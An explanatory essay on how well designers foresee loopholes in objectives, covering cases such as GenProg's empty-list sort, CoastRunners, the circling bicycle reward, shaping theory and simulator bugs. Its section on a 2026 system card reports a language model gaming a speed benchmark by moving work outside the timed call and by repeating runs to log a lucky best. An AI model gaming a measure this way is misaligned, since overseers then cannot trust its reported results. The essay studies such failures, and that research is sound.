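# How well designers foresee loopholes in objectives they wrote themselves

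## Objectives, loopholes and degrees of foresight

People who build AI systems usually write a rule for scoring behaviour, then run a search that tries many variations and keeps the ones that score well, rather than program the behaviour they want line by line. The scoring rule is the *objective*, whoever wrote or chose it is the *designer*, and the search is the *optimiser*. In artificial evolution, the optimiser copies and mutates the best candidates of each generation, and researchers call the objective a fitness function. In reinforcement learning, where a system adjusts its behaviour by trial and error, researchers call the objective a reward function, which gives a number for each step or each attempt.

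An objective usually stands in for something harder to measure. For today's language models, user ratings stand in for helpful conversation and passing tests stands in for working code, as Rogero notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A *loophole* is a way to score well on the objective without doing what the designer intended, and a behaviour that uses one is an *exploit*. Exploiting loopholes is generally called *specification gaming*, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define in *Specification gaming* (2020) as satisfying the letter of an objective while missing the intended outcome. When the objective is a reward, people mostly call it *reward hacking*. MIRI's report describes a progression from simple tricks to deliberate cheating and coordinated cyberattacks as models became more capable, but it finds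 mixed evidence on whether more capable models reward hack more often.

In many of these cases, the designer had written the objective and still did not foresee what it would reward. The cases are therefore rough evidence of how well people can tell what behaviour a rule favours from reading it. People would need the same ability to judge a *stated goal*, one that an AI system truthfully reports in words as its own.

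### The sorting program that returned nothing

GenProg is a tool that repairs faulty computer programs by artificial evolution. Its makers introduced it in 2009; Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, describe how it works. The user supplies a program with a bug, at least one test that the program fails because of the bug (a negative test), and several tests that it already passes (positive tests), which stand for everything the program must go on doing. GenProg then makes altered copies. Each alteration deletes a statement, swaps it for another, or inserts a statement copied from elsewhere in the same program, with a preference for lines that run during the failing test. GenProg compiles every copy, runs the tests on it and computes

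$$\text{fitness}(P) = W_{pos} \times (\text{positive tests } P \text{ passes}) + W_{neg} \times (\text{negative tests } P \text{ passes})$$

where the 2009 experiments set the weights to 1 and 10. Copies with higher fitness leave more offspring, and the search stops when some copy passes every test. It was a small search by any standard: 40 programs at a time, for at most ten generations per run. A successful trial evaluated about 37 candidates on average.

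The tests and the formula together are the objective here, and the evolutionary search is the optimiser. The script that runs the tests and counts the passes is the *grader*. In general, a grader is any program, person or model that applies an objective to an attempt. A grader that is a program for checking answers is also called a verifier. The *environment* is everything a candidate program can touch while the grader scores it, including the machine, its files and the test scripts.

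Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the program's output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, and this program received a perfect score. Lehman, Clune and colleagues recount the case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), a collection of first-hand stories from people who work with artificial evolution.

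The test checks only that $y_i \le y_{i+1}$ for every neighbouring pair in the output $y_1, \dots, y_m$. An empty list has no neighbouring pairs, so it passes. A program that prints the number 7 and stops, whatever the user gave it to sort, would also pass. The test should also require the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input, each as many times as it occurred there.

Nobody would bother to state that condition to a human programmer. Lehman and colleagues attribute the problem to tests written with human coders in mind, which seems right. A person writing a sorting routine would not submit one that outputs nothing, so checking the order catches most of the mistakes a person is likely to make. The Lincoln Lab team applied a test that was adequate for human-written programs to programs produced by automated repair. In a keynote talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a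 Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013) compared program repair to a whiny child who gets into the bathtub as told and then points out that nobody mentioned washing. Weimer added that more tests produced a better repair of the sorting program.

### Four degrees of foresight

Whether anyone foresaw the empty list depends on how strictly foresight is defined. Before the run, a designer looking at the sorting test might have held any of four views.

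| Degree | What the designer would have predicted |
|---|---|
| Foreseeing the case | A program that returns an empty list will pass. |
| Foreseeing the kind | Tests this thin may pass a program that has dropped part of its job. |
| Expecting some failure | Something will go wrong, hard to say what. |
| Expecting nothing | Whatever passes these tests can sort. |

A designer who can name the specific case can close that loophole before the run by adding one line of test code. A designer who knows only the kind of loophole knows where to look and has a reason to write more tests, but doesn't yet know which line to add. One who expects trouble only in general has reason to take general precautions, such as reading the repaired program before using it. A designer who expects nothing has usually not considered the risk at all. Krakovna and colleagues think that the false assumptions behind many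 loopholes are "details that simply never occurred to the designer".

GenProg's makers had foreseen this kind of loophole. Weimer and colleagues wrote in 2009 that too few positive tests "may lead to a repair that sacrifices important functionality". In their example, a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers loops forever when the first number is zero, and the test for the bug checks that the inputs 0 and 55 give 55. One variant passes this test by discarding the algorithm and simply printing the second number. Given 1071 and 1029, it prints 1029, but the right answer is 21. This failure is very similar to the one in the sorting case.

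The warning still does not name this case, and the people who wrote it did not write the sorting test. The only record of what the Lincoln Lab researchers expected is the remark by Lehman and colleagues that in such cases evolution reached top scores "in unforeseen ways". An objective often has more than one designer, as it did here. GenProg's makers chose the rule (count the tests passed), someone else wrote the tests, and the people who knew about this kind of failure were not the ones writing them.

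Designers can also foresee a hazard in one part of a system and miss the same hazard in another. Weimer told the 2013 audience that the GenProg team had expected infinite loops during testing and had dealt with them, but had not expected them during compilation. Some programs, such as language interpreters, run themselves as part of their own build, so a variant with an infinite loop can hang before any test starts.

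By then, such experiences had led Weimer to ask of any test whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. Asking such questions is a form of *audit*, a deliberate search for loopholes in an objective by someone other than the system in training. The question about the empty program would very likely have exposed the flaw in the sorting test quickly. But the checklist comes from the same talk as the sorting story, so its fit to that story cannot count as foresight.

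### Loopholes that the designer accepts

Sometimes a designer sees a loophole and leaves it open. One of the 2009 experiments concerned nullhttpd, a small web server with a flaw in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a server. The flaw let an attacker write into the server's memory. Weimer and colleagues gave GenProg six positive tests, five that fetched something from the server and one that posted data to it. They then removed the POST test and ran GenProg again, and the new "repair" disabled POST.

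The fitness function makes this unavoidable. With five positive tests and one negative test, a server that refuses all POST requests scores 5 + 10 = 15 out of 15. If the sixth positive test is restored, the same server scores 15 out of 16, so the search continues. Weimer and colleagues wrote that the result was "not unreasonable" as a quick fix, and safer than the common practice of switching a server under attack to read-only mode. They explicitly described a tradeoff between a fast repair from few tests and a more human-like one from many.

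This is a loophole by the definition above, since the server lost a function its owners presumably wanted. It should not count as a failure of foresight, at least by the time of publication. It is less clear whether the authors foresaw the problem before they first encountered it. Weimer's talk lists the incident among the lessons of GenProg's first days, which suggests that they may have learned of the problem when it happened.

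The broader decision to rely only on tests was clearly deliberate. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, a retrospective by GenProg's makers, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call it controversial and contrary to research wisdom at the time. They grant that one can always construct a program that satisfies a partial specification and fails the full, unwritten one. As a reason for tolerating this, they give a case study with a web server, in which one repair closed a security hole in the PHP language but also disabled the replacement of single characters in text. When they replayed 12,000 past PHP requests, the share of answers that differed by even one byte was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

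Designers can accept a kind of loophole without knowing how much harm it will do. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches from a larger GenProg study, which had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects. They found correct patches for 2. Of the 110 patches that gave the right output on every test input, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality, which the 2009 paper had warned about. They also re-examined the original system's 11 defects and judged the patches for 9 of them incorrect. The two correct patches were for example programs of under 30 lines, so the incorrect ones included the six-test repair of nullhttpd, which Weimer and colleagues had described as complete.

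Incomplete tests do not explain all of this. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the reported patches gave correct output even on the inputs in the test suite. Some of the test scripts did not check the output at all, only that the program ended with exit code 0, the conventional signal that it finished without an error. GenProg's designers had argued for accepting incomplete tests, but nobody had argued for tests that don't check the output, and there is no sign that anyone knew about them until the outside analysis. The designers had foreseen one kind of failure, published it and decided to accept it, yet their objective still had other loopholes that they had never agreed to.

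### Surprise and hindsight

Most evidence about designers' foresight comes from their reports of having been surprised. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those came from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. They stress that surprise is a fact about the experimenter's experience.

Under this definition, surprise and loopholes are separate. The disabled POST function was a loophole but, in the published experiment, apparently not a surprise. Krakovna and colleagues mention a surprise that was not a loophole, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol that astonished human experts but was a legitimate way of winning. They place such moves and outright exploits on one spectrum of unexpected solutions, and admit that there is no objective way to tell them apart. A solution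 is an exploit if the designer did not want it.

A report of surprise also does not show how much the designer foresaw. The empty list will surprise someone who expected no loophole, and it may also surprise someone who had predicted that a program would drop part of its job but did not know which part.

Lehman and colleagues warn readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. They ask readers to give the original experimenters some leeway for failing to anticipate what is easy to recognise in retrospect. In the sorting case, the explanation of the test's flaw takes a few lines and uses only the definition of order, and anyone who has read it will find it hard to believe they could have missed the flaw. But that reader learned about the test and its flaw together, while the Lincoln Lab researchers had a test that looked sensible,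 no hint that anything was wrong with it, and no list of candidate exploits to check it against.

Lehman and colleagues believe that experimenters are generally well placed to report their own surprise. That is reasonable as a claim about what they felt, but their reports are weaker evidence about foresight because memory can distort in either direction. Hindsight bias may lead experimenters to remember having half expected the result. They may also overstate their surprise, because a good story is better if nobody foresaw the ending. The published collections consist of good stories. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, and *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which introduced another well-known list, focused on behaviours that are clearly hacks. The stories themselves cannot show which distortion is larger.

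A prediction written down before the run avoids both problems, and the 2009 GenProg paper contains a few. Besides the remark about lost functionality, Weimer and colleagues advised users to limit running time, because variants might contain infinite loops, and to test inside a sandbox, because a program that removes one temporary file could in theory evolve into one that deletes every file on the system. Readers can compare these passages with what happened later without relying on anyone's memory. The advice on running time, for example, confirms Weimer's 2013 statement that the team had expected loops in tests. Only Weimer's word supports the claim that nobody expected them in compilation, though there is no particular reason to doubt it.

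A designer who lists a hundred possible exploits will probably be right about one, so any assessment of written predictions has to count the exploits that never happened too. Each prediction also has to be specific enough to be wrong. "The optimiser may do something unexpected" is true of nearly every project and would not have helped anyone write a better sorting test.

### When the objective was right

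*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a related kind of failure, in which a system pursues an unintended goal even though the designer's specification was correct. Such failures are much weaker evidence of how well people read objectives. The paper's main example is an agent in a simulated 3D world that must visit coloured spheres in a certain order, which it does not know at the start. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that too and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe that it was losing reward.

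A designer who read the reward function here and concluded that it rewarded visiting the spheres in the right order would have been correct. But the training runs did not distinguish that goal from following the partner, because both earned the same reward as long as the partner was an expert. Shah and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal, from specification gaming, in which the feedback is wrong and the behaviour that scores best is one that nobody wants.

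They also distinguish three objectives: the ideal objective the designers have in mind, the design objective they write down, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. In the sorting case, the design objective differed from the ideal one. In the spheres case, those two matched, but the agent's behaviour departed from both.

Checking how the objective would score the bad behaviour helps to sort cases into the two groups. The empty list gets full marks from the order test, while following the anti-expert gets a large negative reward. Only in the first case did the designer misjudge what the objective rewards. In the second, the designer failed to anticipate what a system might learn from the training situations. Shah and colleagues regard that as a hard problem too, since nobody can list in advance every way the world may later differ from training.

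The distinction between a badly specified objective and goal misgeneralisation is not always this clear. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to include the choice of training environment, so a training environment with only expert partners could count as a badly specified task. In other cases, too little is known about the training to decide. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. This would be goal misgeneralisation if the people rating its answers had seen few harmful questions and the model had learned to be informative from harmless ones, as may have happened. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred exactly such answers, in which case the objective was at fault.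 One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had been divided, and Shah and colleagues list the case only as a possible example of goal misgeneralisation.

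## Measures that reward the wrong behaviour

The sorting test ran exactly as programmed, but it checked only the order of the output. Many of the best-known loopholes arise in the same way. The simulator and the code work as intended, but the designer has chosen a measure that unwanted behaviour can satisfy more easily than the intended behaviour can.

### Falling over and taking turns

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures in a physics simulation. Each had a body of jointed blocks and a small neural network that drove the joints, and evolution shaped both. To get creatures that could travel over land, Sims scored each one on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, he hoped for clever limbs or snakelike motion. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over. Some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further.

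Sims's other runs exposed bugs in the simulated physics, but this loophole did not depend on one. When a rigid tower of height $h$ metres topples, its centre of mass moves sideways by about $h/2$ metres, so its average speed over ten seconds is about $h/20$ metres per second. A 20-metre tower therefore scores one metre per second without moving a joint, and a taller one scores more. To close the loophole, Sims first ran the simulation with no friction and no effort from the creature until its centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go. He started measuring movement only then, when a tower would already be lying on the ground.

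Another loophole came from the order of the test items. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, studied whether neural networks can learn new associations without losing old ones. Their simulated animals had to learn during their lives which items were food and which were poison, and fitness depended on eating the food and leaving the poison. The researchers foresaw that evolution might produce animals born with the right answers, so they randomly reassigned which items were food and which were poison in every generation.

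That closed one shortcut, but an early version of the experiment left another open because food and poison always alternated. Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers were surprised that networks with almost no connections scored highly without using most of their sensory input. After eating something good, these networks skipped the next item and then ate again. The researchers wanted the animals to learn, but the score counted only correct meals, and an animal could eat correctly without learning because the items alternated.

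The researchers fixed this by shuffling the items. In the published experiment, an animal meets four items a day in random order, two nutritious and two poisonous. A faint trace of the old pattern remains because each item appears once a day. After a nutritious item, two of the other three are poisonous, so skipping the next one is right more often than not. But an animal that remembers its items can soon get all of them right, so it does better than one that follows the pattern.

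### What experts leave out

Lens designers hold a friendly contest at their international conferences. The 1990 problem, the monochromatic quartet, asked for the best four-element lens system with a single type of glass and a focal length of 100 mm. According to Lambda Research's *MQUARTET.LEN*, the top five of the 44 entries were essentially the same, which led people to suspect that this design was the best possible. In *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (2007), Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues used artificial evolution to beat it. They measured the size of the blur spot, the smudge that the system makes of a point of light. The evolved system's blur spot was 0.00167 mm, 23% smaller than the best human entry's 0.00218 mm, but the system was 23 metres long.

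Lehman and colleagues add that one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick and that the design still met the formal specification. (They put the improvement at a factor of two, which does not match the 2007 figures.) It is debatable how far allowing such a thick lens was an oversight. *Monochromatic quartet explained* (1992) acknowledges that the human solution it analyses was not a practical lens either, and that the problem did not require one. Whoever set the contest had deliberately given up practicality. Still, the leading human designs fit on a drawing with a scale bar of a few centimetres, though no rule limited their size.

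The same researchers then worked on a lens for a real client, which had to measure less than 44 mm from the front lens to the detector, with every element less than 30 mm across. In *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, Thibault, Gagné and colleagues (2005) compared the evolved design with one that human experts had produced in about 40 hours. Without manufacturing errors, the evolved lens was better by a factor of almost two. Thibault and colleagues then simulated 20 copies of each design with the small errors that manufacturing introduces. The blur grew by 300% on average for the human design and by 850% for the evolved one, and an error in the thickness of a single element could raise the evolved lens's blur by 1,500%. Nine out of ten copies of the human lens would have a spot under 32 micrometres, compared with 63 micrometres for the evolved lens.

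The objective did not account for manufacturing errors. Thibault and colleagues were not surprised by the result. They explained that human designers discard fragile shapes from experience, and that the shape of a lens is "somewhat difficult to put into numbers". They proposed including tolerance to manufacturing errors in the objective, which seems feasible because they had just computed that tolerance.

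The geology case reflects worse on the experts, because they had chosen the faulty measure themselves. Oil companies set off explosions near the surface, record the echoes, and try to infer how fast sound travels through each part of the ground. Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification*, describe two ways of scoring a guess. One simulates the echoes that the guessed layout would produce and compares them with the recordings. The other, called Semblance, processes the recordings as if the guess were correct and checks whether the reflections line up horizontally, as they must if the guess is correct. Semblance took about a tenth of the computing time, and the experts also considered it more robust.

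The researchers had generated the test recordings from artificial layouts, so they knew the right answer. Evolution produced absurd layouts that had better Semblance than the right answer. Some had a layer of very slow ground between two very fast ones. According to Lehman and colleagues, an expert who examined the layouts said they "cannot be thought as a solution by anyone having even the smallest experience" with seismic data. The team then scored layouts by Semblance for five to ten generations and by simulated echoes for the next two to five, which was enough to eliminate the absurd ones. The best results were off by about 12% on average. Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues (1999) described the work in *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers*.

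Lehman and colleagues attribute such cases to experts' implicit knowledge. Experts find some solutions so ridiculous or unexpected that they do not think to exclude them when they write the fitness function. An optical engineer has probably never had to state a rule against 20-metre lenses, because no colleague would propose one. If this explanation is right, expertise may help little in foreseeing such loopholes, even though it makes them obvious afterwards.

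The geology case supports the explanation and adds to it. Semblance had worked well before, including on data from the North Sea, but that application was one-dimensional. Schoenauer and Sebag point out that earlier work on the general problem had described the ground in restricted ways, such as a fixed arrangement of blocks, while their method allowed almost any arrangement. They suspect that some widely accepted objectives rely on common-sense rules that nobody has written into the search. The restrictions in the earlier work had probably ruled out absurd layouts.

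The ridiculousness of the loophole explains the first two cases less well. Ellefsen and colleagues overlooked a regularity in a schedule they had drawn up themselves, and it isn't absurd for an animal to take advantage of one. As far as anyone has recorded, Sims was thinking about ways to walk and had no particular reason to think about towers.

### A boat race and a brick

Designers in reinforcement learning sometimes use an objective that somebody else wrote. OpenAI wanted to compare learning systems on racing games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets laid out along the course, but none for progress round it. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei admit that they had expected high scores to go with finishing the race.

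The trained boat found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after being hit. It circled there, timing its turns to hit each target just as it reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

The game's makers had designed the score for human players, most of whom try to win the race, much as the Lincoln Lab tests suited human programmers. To find the loophole in advance, someone at OpenAI would have had to check where the targets were and how soon they reappeared. There is no sign that anyone did, or saw a reason to. Clark and Amodei do not report patching the score, but they suggest replacing or supplementing it. The system could imitate human players, learn from people's ratings of its attempts, or infer the usual goal of a race from many similar games. They think a very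 small amount of human feedback might have been enough. They add that inferring the goal from other games could also go wrong, since a system trained on games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might learn that doing so never matters much.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) wrote their own reward for training a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Rewarding only the finished stack did not work, because an arm that starts with random movements practically never builds one. They therefore also rewarded the intermediate stages, a practice called *reward shaping*. In the published version, the arm receives 0.125 at each step when its fingers are around the brick, 0.25 when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 when the bricks are stacked. Further terms rise smoothly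 as the arm gets closer to the next stage.

While designing these components, Popov and colleagues ran into several failures they call unexpected. In one, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. The reward for grasping depended on the height of a single point on the brick, and they had chosen the wrong point. Krakovna and colleagues say the reward used the height of the bottom face. Flipping the brick puts that face on top, which raises it by the height of the brick without the arm having to hold it there.

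According to the published reward table, a raised brick "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". A designer who uses height as a sign of grasping has to make this inference, which holds for the brick as a whole but not for a point on its underside. Krakovna and colleagues write that a fuller specification of stacking would require the bottom face of the red brick to be high, its top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. They remark that it is easy to miss one of these conditions. People certainly do not mention the second when they ask someone to stack bricks.

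Another failure looks similar, but here the reward function appears to have favoured the intended behaviour. The arm held the brick without stacking it, because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Suppose that 100 steps remain. With the published values, holding the brick in the best position earns at most 0.5 per step, or 50 in all. Letting go, earning nothing for five steps and then collecting 1 per step for the stack earns 95. Stacking therefore earns more, at least with these numbers, but the arm could only reach the higher reward by first losing the one it had. A designer could correctly predict that stacking earns the most and still get an arm that never stacks.

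With the final reward, the trained arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. Popov and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of the shaping. When they started some attempts partway through the task, at points taken from the runs of a controller that could already do it, a reward for only the finished stack was enough.

### The bicycle and the sum round a circle

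The classic example of shaping gone wrong comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained a simulated rider to keep its balance while riding to a particular place. To help, they gave it a bonus for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles.

A simplified version of the bonus shows why. The goal is 1,000 metres from the start, and the rider earns one point for every metre they get closer. A rider who goes straight there earns 1,000 points, and the ride ends. A rider who instead circles the starting point at a radius of 25 metres is always between 975 and 1,025 metres from the goal. Each lap earns 50 points on the half that approaches the goal and loses none on the half that moves away. After 20 laps, the circling rider has also earned 1,000 points and can keep earning more. If arriving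 earns an extra 500 points, the circling rider needs ten more laps to catch up.

A circle of radius $r$ earns $2r$ points for $2\pi r$ metres of riding, so circling earns $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, points per metre whatever the radius, compared with 1 point per metre on the straight line. Circling earns more in total only because it never has to stop. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards to some extent, and if the discount is steep enough, the straight ride is still the best one.

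Charging one point for every metre lost removes the incentive. Each lap then earns 50 points and loses 50. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, that this repair is an instance of a general rule. Give every state $s$ of the environment a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, add the reward

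$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the factor by which each further step of delay reduces the value of a reward. An added reward of this form leaves the best behaviour unchanged, whatever the environment and whatever the original reward. The converse is also part of the theorem. For any added reward that lacks this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which it makes a wrong behaviour the best one.

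The first half follows from adding up the bonuses along a route through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. A circular path ends in the state where it started, so without discounting ($\gamma = 1$) the sum is $\Phi(s_0) - \Phi(s_0) = 0$. For the bicycle, $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the goal, so on each lap the 50 points earned by riding toward the goal are lost by riding away from it.

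With $\gamma$ below 1, a single lap no longer sums to zero, but the conclusion still holds. On an endless ride, the term $\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero, leaving a total bonus of $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is 1,000 points here. A ride that reaches the goal, where $\Phi$ is zero, earns the same total. The theorem requires the potential to be zero wherever a ride can end, including at a fall. Since the bonus adds the same amount to every route, it cannot change which route is best.

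Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets in CoastRunners as shaping too, and the theorem shows what was wrong with them. If the potential were the number of different targets hit so far, each target would be rewarded only once, and staying in the lagoon would soon earn nothing more. With a reward of this form, the Lego arm would gain 0.25 when the brick went up and lose it when the brick came down, so holding the brick up would add nothing. Popov and colleagues wrote in their paper that shaping usually changes the solution, but they still rewarded every step in which the brick was up.

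The rule works only if the original reward is right, because it protects whichever behaviour is best under that reward. It would not have helped with the lenses or the geology, where the basic measure was wrong. It also does not ensure that a system learns the best behaviour quickly, although bonuses were added because learning was slow. Cook's *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* points out that even with its bonuses, the bicycle needed 1,700 practice rides and still could not go in a straight line.

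### A stopwatch around part of the work

The same kind of loophole appears in tests of current language models. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, includes a test that asks the model to speed up a program that trains a language model. The score is the speedup. Anthropic equates a speedup of more than 4 times with four to eight hours of human work. Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speedup of almost 52 times, up from 34 for Claude Opus 4.6.

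In some attempts, the model found a function that ran outside the timed call and moved all the relevant computation there, so the timed call only had to look up the result. A user waits for the work both inside and outside the call, but the score depends only on the time spent inside it. Moving work out of the call can therefore raise the score without limit while the user waits as long as before. The timer was accurate, but its designer had assumed that the work would stay inside the call, a natural assumption about someone honestly trying to make a program faster.

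Anthropic says it had not seen this reward hack in these tests before. Its software checks every transcript for cheating and technical faults. Anthropic left the flagged attempts out of the final scores, and people checked all the top-scoring attempts. These steps protect the reported scores but do not by themselves fix the measure.

The system card contains a smaller example, in which keeping the lowest time as the result rewards repeated runs. A user had asked the model to make some code faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. Its notes give a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, yet it recorded a run of 7.473 as a new best. That is 1.4% faster and, by Anthropic's estimate, about two standard deviations from the usual result. If the noise follows a bell curve, about one run in 44 is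 that fast by chance, so 160 repeats should produce three or four of them.

### What the designers had in front of them

None of these loopholes depended on hidden information. The designers had the rule itself and usually the rest of the set-up. It is harder to establish what they expected, and for some cases there is little evidence.

| Case | What the designer had before the run | Foresight that the evidence supports |
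|---|---|---|
| Falling creatures | A one-line score and ordinary mechanics | None on record |
| Alternating food | A schedule of the researchers' own making | Foresaw a different shortcut and closed it; missed this one |
| 23-metre lens | Contest rules with no limit on size | The contest accepted impractical designs in general |
| Fragile lens | A client's list of requirements | None in the objective, though lens designers knew the kind |
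| Absurd geology | A measure that experts trusted | Expecting nothing: the experts thought it the more robust choice |
| CoastRunners | The game and its scoring | Expecting nothing: OpenAI assumed that score and race went together |
| Flipped brick | A reward built up piece by piece | Perhaps the kind; the warning appeared together with the failures |
| Circling bicycle | A bonus with no matching penalty | None on record |
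| Timed call | The program and the position of the timer | Expecting some failure: checks for cheating were in place |

No designer in the table is on record as having foreseen the exploit, partly because a designer who foresees one closes the loophole and has nothing to report. Sims may have done this with his swimming creatures. He scored them by their greatest distance from the starting point, so that swimming in circles would not score well, and gave extra weight to speed late in the test, so that a single push at the start would not be enough. The first precaution addresses much the same loophole that appeared in the bicycle case four years later. It is not known whether Sims thought of it in advance or added it after watching creatures swim in circles.

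The cases also differ in how much work it would have taken to find the loophole. For the tower, the alternating food, the bicycle and the timer, the hard part is thinking of the behaviour, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough after that. The geology and the long lens are harder. Even a geologist who suspected that Semblance might favour an absurd layout would have had to find one that scored higher than the true one, among countless layouts no geologist would draw, and it took an evolutionary search to do that.

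## Flaws in the simulator, the test code or the surroundings

An objective can match what its designer wants and still reward something else, because a score depends on more than the rule. Write $E(b)$ for the result that a behaviour $b$ produces in the environment $E$, and $R$ for the rule that turns a result into a number. The optimiser then searches for behaviour with a high value of

$$\text{score}(b) = R(E(b))$$

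A designer who reads only $R$ has to remember or imagine $E$. If what they picture differs from the actual environment, their prediction can be wrong, however well they have read the rule.

Most of the objectives below fit in a sentence. Their designers understood the rules they had written but did not know everything about the simulators, test scripts and other programs around them.

### Energy from nowhere

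Sims's swimming creatures earned fitness for travelling fast and far through simulated water. The score was sound, but the physics simulation was flawed. It at first used Euler's method, a simple technique that advances a simulation in small time steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. Lehman and colleagues report that this worked well for typical motion, but that errors could build up when something moved quickly. Some creatures twitched small body parts very fast, which gave them energy their muscles had not supplied and moved them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

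A weight on a spring shows how this can happen. For a position $x$, a velocity $v$ and a time step of length $h$, Euler's method computes

$$x_{new} = x + h v, \qquad v_{new} = v - h\,\omega^2 x$$

where $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the number of swings per second. Without friction, a real spring keeps its energy, which is proportional to $v^2 + \omega^2 x^2$. Putting the new values into that expression shows that every step multiplies the energy by $1 + h^2\omega^2$. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a spring that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy each second, which a viewer would hardly notice. A spring that swings ten times a second ends the second with about fifty times the energy it started with.

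Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different error. The collision code threw them into the air when the corners of two of their body parts touched in a certain way.

In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims mentions a reel of outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating". By the time he published the work in 1994, he had moved to a more accurate method than Euler's, one that adjusts its own step size, and he thought it inevitable that evolving creatures would exploit any bug that leaks energy, even a rounding error. He foresaw this kind of loophole, but he may well have learned about it from the creatures, even though the weakness of Euler's method had long been textbook knowledge.

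Nick Cheney's team had a similar problem with soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how short its time steps needed to be for each robot. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, which made the steps long enough that the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, and these pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

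Many simulators treat the ground as a very stiff spring. If a cell is already at depth $d$ when the simulator first detects contact, the cell gains the energy of a spring of stiffness $k$ compressed by $d$, which is $\tfrac{1}{2}kd^2$, although nothing did the work of compressing it. Doubling the time step lets the cell sink about twice as deep and gain about four times as much energy. The rule for choosing the time step was sensible for bodies that people had designed for other reasons, but it became a loophole because evolution could change the number of cells. Cheney's team increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the time step was calculated.

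In both projects, the researchers could at least have read the rules of the simulated physics. The makers of NERO, a 2005 video game in which players train robots by artificial evolution, had less chance to do so. Players put up walls so that the robots would learn to walk round them, but the robots kept evolving a wiggle that let them climb over the walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in Torque, NERO's game engine.

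### A crashed opponent, a vanished force and missing files

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's students at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament in five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could output moves very far from the centre. Evolution favoured networks that opened with such a move because they won a lot of games. The other programs enlarged their internal copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. At one byte per square, a board a million squares on each side would need a terabyte of memory.

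Winning is about as clear as an objective can be, and the network did win. Its author would have had to know how other students' programs stored the board to predict how it would win.

In the same year Robert Feldt evolved control software for a brake that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software varies the pressure on two drums attached to it. Programs earned high scores for putting little mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. The top-scoring programs produced a force too large for the memory set aside for it, so the number rolled over to zero, as a six-digit mileage counter returns to 000000 after 999999. The fitness function then received a force of zero and, as designed, gave it a perfect score.

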